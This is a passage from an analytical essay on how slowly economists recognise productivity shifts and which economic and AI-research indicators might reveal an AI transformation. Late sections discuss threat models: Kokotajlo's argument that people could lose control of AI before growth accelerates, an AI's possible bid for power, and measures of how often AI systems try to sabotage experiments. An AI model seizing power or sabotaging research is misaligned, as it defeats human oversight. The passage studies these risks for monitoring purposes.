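*This row also assumes that the analyst knows the model's parameters, which makes only a small difference.

Uncertainty in the table is a variance, and the typical error is its square root, so the error shrinks by less than the variance does. After twelve more years of data, the variance is 0.26 times its initial value, so an economist's typical error about the trend in labor productivity is still about half (0.51) as large as at the beginning.

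Revisions do matter, and they arrive slowly. For labor productivity, the model gives just over half of its weight to corrections published several years after the first release. Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, traced the problem to the way statisticians calculate productivity. Output and hours usually rise and fall together, so their ratio varies less than output does, and a measurement error of a given size is larger relative to that variation. Revisions to output and inputs are also too weakly correlated to cancel out.

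Official estimates of underlying growth in a single year can change a decade later. The CBO first estimated that total factor productivity, with the effects of the business cycle removed, grew 1.2 percent in 2010. It later cut the figure to 0.6 percent, then raised it to 3.0 percent in March 2021. Estimates of actual growth that year stayed near 3 percent throughout, so the revisions reflected changes in the CBO's view of how much of that growth was a temporary rebound from the recession.

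### A faster method and the slowdown it missed

Kahn and Rich tried to shorten the wait by looking at workers' pay and spending as well as their productivity. If a rise in productivity lasts, pay and spending should eventually rise at the same rate, so the shift should appear in all three series, unlike noise particular to one of them. Kahn and Rich (2003) had found earlier that productivity data alone were not enough to identify a change in trend.

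Their model is related to the Markov-switching models used for recessions. It assumes that trend growth is always either high, at 2.9 percent, or low, at 1.3 percent, and calculates the probability of each from productivity, hourly pay, consumption and hours worked. Run on the data available each August, it showed a distinct rise in the probability of high growth by 1998 and near certainty by 1999. The model dates the shift to 1997, so the lag was one to two years. Most economists accepted the shift only during the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing although the economy shrank.

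In the third quarter of 2005, the model's probability of a return to low growth began to increase because hourly pay was rising slowly. Statisticians then revised the pay figures upward, and by November 2006 the probability of low growth was below 5 percent. Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and concluded that the trend was still close to 3 percent.

The alarm was probably correct. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) gives average growth in business-sector labor productivity as 3.22 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.33 percent from 2004 to 2015. The model had been right about the 1990s shift, the only one on which Kahn and Rich could test it in real time, but it was wrong about the next one. There were too few past cases to show how reliable it was, as with the recession classifiers that fit fifteen recessions without an error.

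The forecasters' average estimate of trend growth reached 2.6 percent in early 2004, its highest value in the table, just as the fast growth was ending. If productivity had then grown 1.33 percent every year, the updating rule would have lowered the estimate from 2.6 to about 2.0 percent by 2009 and 1.7 percent by 2014. Economists may not agree that a nine-year period of fast growth has started until it is more than half over, and they are then slow to notice that it has ended.

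Financial markets offer little help in recognizing a change. When Kahn and Rich added share prices to their model, the model's probabilities became more erratic, even with hindsight. Edge and colleagues studied long-term interest rates in a simulated economy where productivity growth rises permanently by one point. If everyone recognizes the change at once, long-term rates rise quickly and employment and investment fall sharply. If people use the updating rule, they treat the first good years as luck, so employment and investment boom while interest rates climb slowly over a decade. The late 1990s looked more like the second case, in which bond traders learn no faster than everyone else and so can't give early warning.

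### Greenspan's early suspicion

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected the productivity acceleration of the 1990s early. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces the subject through the transcripts of the Fed's policy meetings. On 22 December 1992, Greenspan suggested that years of spending on computers might at last be raising productivity because good software had become available. His evidence was largely what business leaders had said about changes in their factories and offices.

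The staff had a reasonable answer. A few months earlier, David Stockton had told the policymakers that productivity always picks up early in a recovery, and that many people had mistaken such a rebound in the early 1980s for a better trend in productivity growth. At the time, the staff estimated the trend at 1 percent.

Greenspan kept returning to the idea. In December 1995 he called it a hypothesis and said that nobody would be sure for probably five to ten years. In 1996 he asked two staff economists, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, to examine the productivity figures industry by industry. They found that, according to the official data, productivity in unincorporated service businesses had been falling by about half a percent a year for two decades. Few people found this plausible, and Greenspan used it to argue that both the data and the staff's forecasts of rising inflation were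 unreliable. The staff raised its estimate of the trend to 1.5 percent in May 1998.

This record is a weaker case of early recognition than it first appears. Most economists now date the acceleration to about 1995, so there was no shift to recognize in 1992. Revised figures show that productivity grew by only 0.5 percent in 1993. Corrado and Slifman's finding was also weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seemed, because a twenty-year error would have lowered measured growth before the acceleration as well as during it. Even so, Greenspan had correctly identified where the gains would come from, and by 1996 the anecdotes were a better guide than the published statistics.

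### The cost of late recognition in the 1970s

The slowdown of the 1970s did more damage because policymakers relied on the old trend. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) reconstructed the output gap, the difference between actual and potential output, as it appeared in the data published at the time. A negative gap suggests idle workers and factories, and so room to lower interest rates.

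In 1970, the official estimate of growth in potential output was 4.3 percent a year. The government cut it to 4 percent in 1974, 3.75 in 1976, 3.5 in 1977 and 3 in 1979. Actual growth from 1970 to 1998 averaged 2.8 percent. Because errors in a growth rate accumulate, overestimating it by one point a year makes the estimated level of potential output five points too high after five years. By 1975, the published output gap differed from later estimates by more than ten points.

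Orphanides used the Taylor rule, a well-known formula for setting interest rates, to show what such an error does:

interest rate = inflation + 2 + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

With inflation at 4 percent and a true gap of zero, the rule gives an interest rate of 7 percent. A central bank that wrongly believes the gap is −6 sets it at 4 percent. The first two terms keep the interest rate 2 points above inflation, the normal level under the rule, so policy settles only when the last two terms cancel. With a perceived gap of −6, they cancel when inflation is 8 percent, although the central bank is aiming for 2 percent.

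When Orphanides applied the rule to 1970s data as first published, it gave interest rates close to those the Federal Reserve set. The minutes support this account. In August 1970, the policymakers were evenly split. One governor argued that without lower rates, output would be 5.5 to 6 percent below potential by the following spring, and the committee lowered them.

Late recognition of the productivity slowdown was only one source of the error in the estimated output gap. Early figures also understated actual output, which accounted for as much as five points of the error in 1975. In addition, officials assumed that unemployment could fall to 4 percent without raising inflation, while later estimates for the period put that level near 6 percent.

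The main objection is that better estimates might not have changed policy. *The Great Inflation of the Seventies* (Nelson, 2004) argues that policymakers did not believe inflation was mainly a monetary problem. *How Did It Happen?* (Nelson, 2022) extends the argument to Britain and the United States, where officials thought restraining demand was neither effective nor necessary for controlling inflation. A policymaker who blames inflation on unions and oil prices has no strong reason to raise interest rates, whatever the estimated output gap.

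The two explanations are compatible. In 2004 Nelson ruled out every rival explanation except the one based on the output gap, and he and Kalin Nikolov found that both errors contributed substantially in Britain. The errors may also have reinforced each other. If inflation rises while the economy seems to have plenty of idle capacity, the estimate of idle capacity is probably wrong, but an official who thinks inflation has other causes won't draw that conclusion.

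Bullard and Eusepi (2003), in *Did the Great Inflation Occur Despite Policymaker Commitment to a Taylor Rule?*, tested the late-recognition explanation in a model where the central bank and the public both have to learn about a productivity slowdown. In the model, the slowdown produced a large part of 1970s inflation. But inflation then stayed high for much too long, and it matched the actual fall of the early 1980s only when they also lowered the central bank's inflation target in 1980. Late recognition can therefore plausibly explain much of the rise in inflation, but it took a change of policy to end it.

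### A change that nobody was looking for

Economists can also miss a change in how much growth varies. The American economy became much steadier in 1984. The standard deviation of annual GDP growth fell from 2.7 percentage points in 1960–1983 to 1.6 in 1984–2001, according to *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (Stock and Watson, 2002). The staff report *Output Fluctuations in the United States* (McConnell and Perez Quiros, 1998) documented the break in June 1998, fourteen years after it happened. The first published articles to identify it appeared in 1999 and 2000.

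The statistical evidence was available much sooner. In McConnell and Perez Quiros's figures, the variance of the unpredictable part of quarterly growth fell by almost four-fifths. If nothing had changed, the chance of eight quarters in a row being that calm would have been about 1 percent. An economist testing for such a break could therefore have had good reason to suspect one by 1986. The risk of a false alarm justified some caution, but it can hardly explain a fourteen-year delay. Most economists were studying the growth rate and assumed its variability was constant.

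That assumption made the recession models less accurate. McConnell and Perez Quiros found that a standard Markov-switching model could identify the 1990–1991 recession only if they left out the volatile years before 1984. With those years included, the model's estimate of a typical recession was so severe that it classified a mild one as ordinary noise. Anyone monitoring a warning system therefore needs to check for changes in the noise as well as in the signal.

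### Computers and the Industrial Revolution

When a new technology is the cause, there is an additional delay before growth changes at all. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a mismatch economists still call the productivity paradox. Reed College's *Case of the Day* reports that productivity grew slowly for about two decades after 1973, even as computers spread, and that growth picked up in the mid-1990s. *The Productivity Paradox* (Freund, 2018) notes that by 2018 economists were raising the same puzzle about robots.

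The economic historian Paul David offered one explanation, which Greenspan repeated to colleagues at the Federal Reserve. Factories gained little from electric power until owners reorganized production around it, and offices had to do the same with computers. There were also few computers at first. In one sample of large firms that Anderson and Kliesen cite, information technology rose from 2 percent of capital spending in 1982 to nearly 16 percent in 1994.

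Data from individual firms showed the gains first. In a 1993 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied several hundred large companies from 1987 to 1991 and estimated that an extra dollar of computer capital added about 81 cents of output a year. The paper came about six years before most forecasters raised their estimates of the national trend. The result could not prove that a national acceleration was coming, because well-run companies may simply have bought more computers, but it was a better clue than the national statistics of the time.

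Leading economists of the Industrial Revolution had even less evidence to work with. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all expected growth to end eventually, with the scarcity of good land as one of the main limits. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that they were unaware of an industrial revolution around them, and that their theories ruled one out. Other people did notice something unusual, such as the magistrate Patrick Colquhoun, who marvelled in 1814 at how far British manufacturing had come in thirty years. But the phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884.

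Their failure is easier to understand because growth was so slow. Modern estimates put growth in British income per person at around half a percent a year in the early nineteenth century, and nobody was compiling national output. If the growth rate had risen permanently by half a percentage point in 1780, a statistician with modern accounts, as noisy from quarter to quarter as Hamilton's American figures, would have needed about 41 years, until the early 1820s, to detect the change.

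## Watching the economy for an AI transformation

Economists who wait for a new productivity trend to become obvious could notice an AI transformation many years late. Some have therefore tried to decide in advance which economic statistics should change if one is under way. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed six tests for a point beyond which improvements in information technology would make growth keep accelerating, and concluded that it was not near.

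### Nordhaus's tests

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014, by the estimate in Nordhaus (2017), an earlier draft, yet growth did not take off. An economy also needs labor, energy and materials, so the effect of cheap computing depends on how easily it can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. In the standard model,

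capital's share of income ÷ labor's share = constant × (effective capital ÷ labor)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Effective capital adjusts for quality, so a machine that becomes twice as good counts as two. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, and effective capital per worker then grows a hundredfold, which takes 48 years at 10 percent a year. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 1.25, capital's share rises to 56 percent. If σ is 0.8, it falls to 14 percent. With a constant workforce, economic growth is roughly capital's share times the growth of effective capital. The same 10 percent growth in effective capital would therefore raise economic growth from 3.3 to 5.6 percent a year in the first case and lower it to 1.4 percent in the second.

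According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Nordhaus's example used an elasticity of 1.25 and improvement of 10 percent a year. Growth in the simulation accelerated slowly, so even a real singularity of this kind could look like ordinary good luck for decades.

When information gets cheaper, its share of consumer spending rises only if people buy enough more of it to outweigh the lower price. Nordhaus found that among 89 categories of American consumption going back to 1929, those whose prices fell tended to lose share. Spending therefore drifts toward things that do not get cheaper, which holds back overall growth.

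Four of the six tests failed. Productivity growth was not accelerating, for example, and capital was not growing relative to output. The two that passed were the capital share of income and the share of information assets in the capital stock, which was then only 6 or 7 percent, as Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reported. Both were rising, but at that pace the singularity would be about a century away.

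A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity* objected that the tests use fairly short series and a model with strong assumptions about how technology changes. David Roodman's model of world output, which Kokotajlo cites, uses a longer series and gives a very different date, with a median projection of infinite output in 2047. Neither extrapolation includes direct evidence about AI.

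The economist John Quiggin notes in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant for decades, which implies an elasticity of demand for computing close to one. If demand for AI grows faster than its price falls, AI could take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform coding and mathematics but leave much of the rest of the economy unchanged. In November 2026, Quiggin found the second outcome a little more plausible but thought nobody could tell for sure.

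### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab turned Nordhaus's exercise into a regular monitor, the Transformation Tracker, which keeps three of the six tests. The lab dropped the elasticity because current estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and unmeasured productivity growth because there is no regular data on it. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because a transformation could push it either way. The ratio would rise if machines piled up before they raised output, but it should fall in a fully automated economy because each unit of capital would produce more and more. The lab added other series, mostly for growth, energy and interest rates.

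| Indicator | Why it should rise | Evidence, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Labor no longer limits output | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Technology improves faster | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Each unit of output needs fewer hours | Neutral |
| Capital share in electronics, whole supply chain | Machines make machines | Neutral |
| Highest capital share in any sector, whole supply chain | Machines make machines | Neutral |
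| Growth in primary energy use | More machines need more energy | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Computing needs electricity | Mild |
| Ten-year real interest rate | People expect to be richer, and capital earns more | Mild |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Firms shift toward computing | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Firms shift toward software | Mild |
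| Capital share of income | Machines replace labor | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Firms shift toward ideas and code | Strong |

The supply-chain measures show what share of the money spent on a product goes to owners of capital rather than workers, at the producer and all its suppliers. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human labor.

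To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight line to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and estimates how deviations from the line persist from one period to the next. It then simulates an artificial history with those properties, fits a new line to it because the original line could be slightly wrong, and simulates the years after 2019 from there. Repeating this many times gives a range of values that might have occurred without a transformation. The lab compares the indicator's latest one-year average with this range. It counts a value at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence of a transformation, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence.

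The most important choice is where to center the simulations. The lab holds the line flat at its 2010 level instead of extending it past 2010. A hypothetical share that had risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997, with deviations of about one point, would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026. That is nearly five standard deviations and would count as strong evidence, even though the share's path had not changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

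Both strong readings fit this description. In its notes, the lab describes the capital share and the share of software and research as continuing a historical upward trend. The lab deliberately chose the flat line so that a continuing trend counts as evidence, and a steady shift from labor to capital is part of what a transformation would look like. But that shift was under way long before generative AI. If the lab extended the historical trend instead, both indicators would probably be neutral.

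The mild readings are also weaker evidence of a transformation than they look. Information equipment has only regained the share it had in the early 2000s. Even without a transformation, about a fifth of the indicators should be above the 80th percentile at any time. Leaving out the two that continue old trends, four of ten are above it. If the indicators were independent, four or more would be above it by chance about 12 percent of the time. The actual chance is higher because several of them measure overlapping things.

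The Stanford Digital Economy Lab itself saw no decisive evidence. In May, its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) graded seven indicators neutral and three mild. The July reading differed only in the real interest rate, which the lab had still graded neutral in June. The lab changed that grade without changing its comment that rates were elevated but not decisively unusual.

The tracker would be slow to confirm a sudden change. If productivity growth jumped from 2 to 4 percent in January, a one-year average would show only half the increase by the end of June, and publication would take weeks more. The lab chose measures where effects should "ultimately" become visible rather than early signs, so the tracker is better suited to confirming a transformation than to detecting one early.

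### What should move first

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) list indicators in the order they expect them to change. They expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and only later do national productivity and employment change. Data on the early indicators also arrive soonest. For instance, the Census Bureau surveys firms about AI use every two weeks, while productivity figures are quarterly.

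By July 2026 the early stages were well under way, but the later ones were not. Soto and colleagues sorted industries by how much of their work AI could affect and compared their productivity growth. The most exposed industries, such as finance and information, grew faster, but the gap in growth rates between them and the rest had not widened much. A widening gap would be stronger evidence of an AI effect, because exposed industries may have been growing faster for other reasons.

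Experiments find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks. If coding takes up 30 percent of a programmer's week and AI halves the time, the programmer saves at most 15 percent of the week, and the firm gains nothing if the extra code waits for a reviewer. In Jones and Tonetti's model of automation, growth accelerates very slowly even after machines do most tasks, because the tasks that people still do, the "weak links", limit output.

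Surveys of American firms in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that executives perceived larger gains than the measurements showed. The executives might be too optimistic, but Greenspan's contacts in the 1990s noticed gains before the statistics showed them.

Some gains from AI may never appear in economic statistics. Statisticians often infer the output of a service from its revenue, so if a law firm uses AI to do the same work for half the price, measured output falls unless the price index captures the cut. The economist Michael Spence believes the transformation may barely register in the data, according to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026). If Spence is right, a flat productivity series is weak evidence against a transformation.

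### Does AI already show in the data?

A second group at the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reviewed the evidence up to June 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found little effect on the whole economy, with small and mixed effects on jobs and a small effect on productivity. Productivity growth had picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects, with most of the transition ahead.

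The clearest evidence on the other side concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for one in six American workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates their results every month for a fixed group of 25,000 firms. Since ChatGPT appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. By April 2026, the total fall was about 12 percent and the total rise about 7 percent.

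A change like this can easily go unnoticed in national figures. Workers of that age held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample, and the most exposed fifth of occupations held 38.3 percent. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, a 12 percent fall in employment among those in the most exposed fifth would remove only about 0.3 percent of all jobs.

Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was no stronger in firms that encouraged the use of AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work, although the pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains after they control for remote work. Another study found that some of the decline may have started before ChatGPT. The payroll data are useful for detecting a change for young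 workers, but they can't establish its cause.

The productivity case for an AI transformation rests on one industry, the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector rose 13.70 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 percent in the whole economy. From 2010 to 2026, growth averaged 7.68 percent in the sector and 1.22 percent in the whole economy.

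The information sector has only 1.8 percent of jobs, but its output per worker in early 2024 was about four times the national average, according to St. Louis Fed figures. This implies that it produces roughly 7 percent of national output. The sector's growth was 6 points above its own average, which at a 7 percent share adds a little over 0.4 points to the whole economy's growth. The economy's growth was 0.95 points above average, so the sector accounts for slightly less than half of the pickup.

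That is a sizable contribution, but it doesn't show that AI made workers more productive. Data centers employ few people and sell a lot of computing, so building more of them raises output per worker. Some of the increase may just be the AI industry's own growth. The increase also covers only one year, in a sector that was already growing fast.

### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

Later figures look stronger. On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labor productivity growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, up from an estimate of 3.6 percent a month earlier. Output grew at the same rate, and hours were unchanged. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over four quarters, compared with 2.1 percent in the Bureau's earlier *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The workers' share of output was 52.7 percent, the lowest since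 the series began in 1947.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics called 4.9 percent the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020. In March 2026, however, it had put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent, so it must since have revised that quarter below 4.9. Anyone who had declared an AI boom based on the 5.2 percent figure would have relied on a number that was later lowered, and the 4.9 percent figure is just as open to revision.

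Hours are uncertain too. When the bureau incorporated the payroll benchmark, it lowered its count of hours for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 but did not change output, which raised measured productivity. If Baker is right that some of the jobs the benchmark removed were real, part of that gain is a measurement error.

Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. If productivity growth is as noisy as GDP growth in Hamilton's expansions, the standard error over these 27 quarters is 3.2/√27, or about 0.6 points, so the 0.8-point rise is only 1.3 standard errors. The rise could reflect a shift in trend or just chance, and nearly three years of the period came before ChatGPT.

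The answer also depends on which part of the economy an observer looks at. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations and fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing. An observer who picks a sector after seeing the data can find support for very different views.

The scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) give an idea of which changes would show up in these figures. In the mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to annual GDP growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point, which would be invisible for years. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent, workers receive 45 percent of income instead of 60, and unemployment among people in cognitive jobs approaches 20 percent, which anyone would notice without a statistical test.

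### Why imported equipment adds little to GDP

AI already shows up in one part of the national accounts, because companies are spending heavily on data centers. That spending raises GDP only to the extent that companies buy things produced in the United States, because the calculation subtracts imports.

If a company buys $10 billion of servers and $7 billion of that pays for imported parts, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7 billion, so GDP rises by $3 billion. If the full $10 billion pays for imports, GDP does not change.

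In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn calculated that investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. Statisticians had just revised the investment and import estimates upward. They also raised their estimate of overall GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, according to Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, but the AI equipment boom was not an obvious reason for the increase.

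Soto and colleagues found a larger net contribution in 2025 and early 2026, though it varied a lot from quarter to quarter and shrank when imports jumped. Their estimate includes data center and power plant construction, which depends more on local labor and materials. It requires assumptions about which spending counts as AI and how much of it is imported, because the national accounts don't list AI separately.

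Investment figures therefore measure how much companies are betting on AI, but the effect on growth depends on what the equipment does once installed. Dollar amounts can also mislead, because the boom has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other components. Carollo and colleagues judged these increases large enough to raise overall inflation.

### Interest rates as an early signal

Output and productivity can respond only after AI has changed how people work. Interest rates could respond as soon as people expect it to. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish developed this argument for real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In the simplest version,

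real interest rate = impatience + expected growth in consumption

With impatience at 1 percent and growth at 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. Suppose everyone becomes certain that growth will jump to 30 percent seven years from now. Average growth over the next decade is then 9.7 percent, and the ten-year rate should rise at once to nearly 11 percent. Chow and colleagues argue that fear of extinction would have the same effect, since people who don't expect to be alive have no reason to save. An observer therefore can't tell from a rise in rates whether investors expect a good outcome or a terrible one.

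The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also gives a second reason for interest rates to rise. If machines become more productive, companies will pay more to borrow money for them.

Chow and colleagues support the theory with international data in which faster growth and higher long-term real rates tend to go together. The American evidence for an AI effect is much thinner. The tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds, and its July reading was only mild.

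Investors may take the possibility seriously even when the reading is weak. If they gave the boom in the example a 10 percent chance, the ten-year rate would rise by only about half a point. Ordinary events can move rates that much. Mutikani reported that in December 2026 the Federal Reserve was expected to raise its policy rate by a quarter point to a range of 4.00 to 4.25 percent, and that markets leaned toward another increase in January. An observer would have to separate the effect of such expectations from the effect of any change in beliefs about AI.

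The ten-year bond yield also doesn't reflect a transformation that people expect in year eleven. A thirty-year yield would, but it would also reflect everything else they expect over the additional two decades.

Another objection is that not everyone may expect to gain from AI. Workers who think it will take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would push interest rates down. If most of the income from AI went to a few people who already save most of what they earn, national growth would be less closely linked to how much ordinary people save.

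The theory also assumes that investors recognize the change before everyone else does, but in the late 1990s bond traders apparently learned no faster than forecasters. A trader who is convinced that AI will transform the economy can bet against long-term bonds, but makes money only once other traders agree. Long-term real rates therefore reflect what investors as a group believe, and they will rise late if investors recognize the change late. A sharp rise in these rates with no other explanation would be worth investigating, but stable rates are only weak evidence that AI is not about to transform the economy.

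### Could the decisive change come before growth?

Relying on any of these indicators means assuming that the economy is the right place to look. Kokotajlo disputes this because people could lose control of AI before growth accelerates. He argues that both would result from new AI capabilities, but the capabilities may differ, and so may the time each takes to have its effect. Without a specific reason, there is no basis for expecting the two to arrive together.

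An AI transformation could begin without faster economic growth, and cost is one reason. To speed up the world economy, AI has to do a large share of ordinary jobs, so it has to be cheaper than the people who do them. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run would not be, but a political faction might still find it worth the money. Governments could also keep their best systems secret, so research could advance quickly while the systems on sale did little for growth.

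Kokotajlo uses European conquest as his historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output appeared to be on the same path it had followed since antiquity. He warns against relying on the comparison, since other cases might fit AI better, but the conquest shows that power can shift on a very large scale without a visible change in growth.

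Kokotajlo also rejects growth as a measure of how suddenly AI would arrive. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so obvious upheaval would come before the fastest growth. Kokotajlo replies that people could lose control before the upheaval begins, in which case the warning would come too late.

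One argument for watching economic output is that it is concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo would rather have a vague measure of the right thing than a precise measure of something else. That is reasonable for deciding what to worry about, but harder to accept for a trigger rule, which needs a number.

A stronger objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so some acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo answers that a noticeable acceleration might require AI to automate perhaps 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then it could probably do enough to cause a loss of control. The disagreement depends on the 30 percent figure, which is a guess. Jones and Tonetti's weak links make his view more plausible, because they imply that AI could do most tasks for years while growth barely rose. But weak links, such as the officials and soldiers who would have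 to cooperate, could also delay an AI's bid for power.

Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better guide than output. Soto and colleagues describe financial markets as highly responsive to news about AI, while national output and employment show little effect. But share prices depend on expected profits, which can diverge from what AI systems are able to do. If customers refused to pay enough to cover the cost of the data centers, as Quiggin thinks possible, AI companies could lose much of their value while their systems kept improving.

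## Watching AI capability and AI research

Before AI can change national output, its developers have to build better systems and put them to use. The earliest signs of a transition should therefore appear inside a handful of companies, in what their models can do and how they do research. Those companies hold nearly all the evidence and publish only some of it, often months later.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

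*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects. The table lists eight that track how far automation has gone. Most of the others, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments, concern human oversight.

| Measure | What it captures | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Computing costs as a percentage of all AI research spending | Company accountants | Bigger training runs or dearer chips raise it without any automation |
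| Researchers' time | Hours spent coding, running experiments, and directing or checking AI | Companies, once they install tracking software | It misses thinking time and shifts with company priorities |
| Use of computing power | The split between training, experiments, the company's own use of AI, and customers | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates from spending | Customer demand or more efficient software also changes the split |
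| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, and how widely their performance varies | Personnel departments; outsiders can count some staff on LinkedIn | Companies may keep hiring until AI removes the last human bottleneck |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps | Companies | People misjudge their own speed |
| Research tests | AI scores on tasks such as replicating a published paper | Mostly public | Test tasks are tidier than real work, and answers leak into training data |
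| Computing efficiency | The yearly fall in computing needed to reach a given score | Companies; outsiders have to estimate | It doesn't show whether AI caused the gain |
| Permission lists | Actions AI may take without human approval | Companies | Staff may not follow the written rules |

Capital's share of research spending is among the easiest measures to collect, because companies already keep the accounts. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, mostly salaries, has a capital share of 75 percent. If chip prices rise by a third, the share goes up to 80 percent even though nobody's job has changed. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how computing power is split between the company's own use of AI and its customers' use. If the company's own use grows much faster, automation is a more likely explanation for a rising capital share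 than higher prices or a bigger business.

Even an accurate measure of how much research is automated could understate the most important step. Suppose research consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI does each task in a hundredth of the time a person needs. With nine tasks automated, a project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its former time, so research runs about nine times as fast as it did without AI. When AI takes over the tenth, research runs a hundred times as fast. The automated share rises only from 90 to 100 percent, but the speed increases about elevenfold. Chan and colleagues name high-level research direction as a plausible last bottleneck.

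They also concede that many of the measures lag because they record automation that has already happened. Test scores come earlier but are a poor guide to how much a company is automating. A company could also understate its automation to avoid regulation, and outsiders would struggle to catch it.

### What researchers believe about their own speed

Staff surveys are cheap to run, and the people answering them see the work every day. The best evidence on whether such people can judge their own speed comes from a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

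The programmers in METR's study expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer. The economists and machine learning experts METR consulted were even further off, predicting savings of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

The slowdown result is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the original programmers finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and 47 new recruits finished 4 percent faster, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) thought the true gain was probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed the tasks where AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment. As with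 the firms that don't answer the payroll survey, the missing cases differed from the ones that remained, and here they were missing because AI was useful.

The finding that the programmers misjudged their own speed has not gone out of date in the same way, because no later trial has shown that people now judge it well. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey cited in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly calibrated such answers are.

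Output counts have a similar weakness. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each contributing about eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. A METR note used the same figure to argue that researchers' productivity had plausibly more than doubled.

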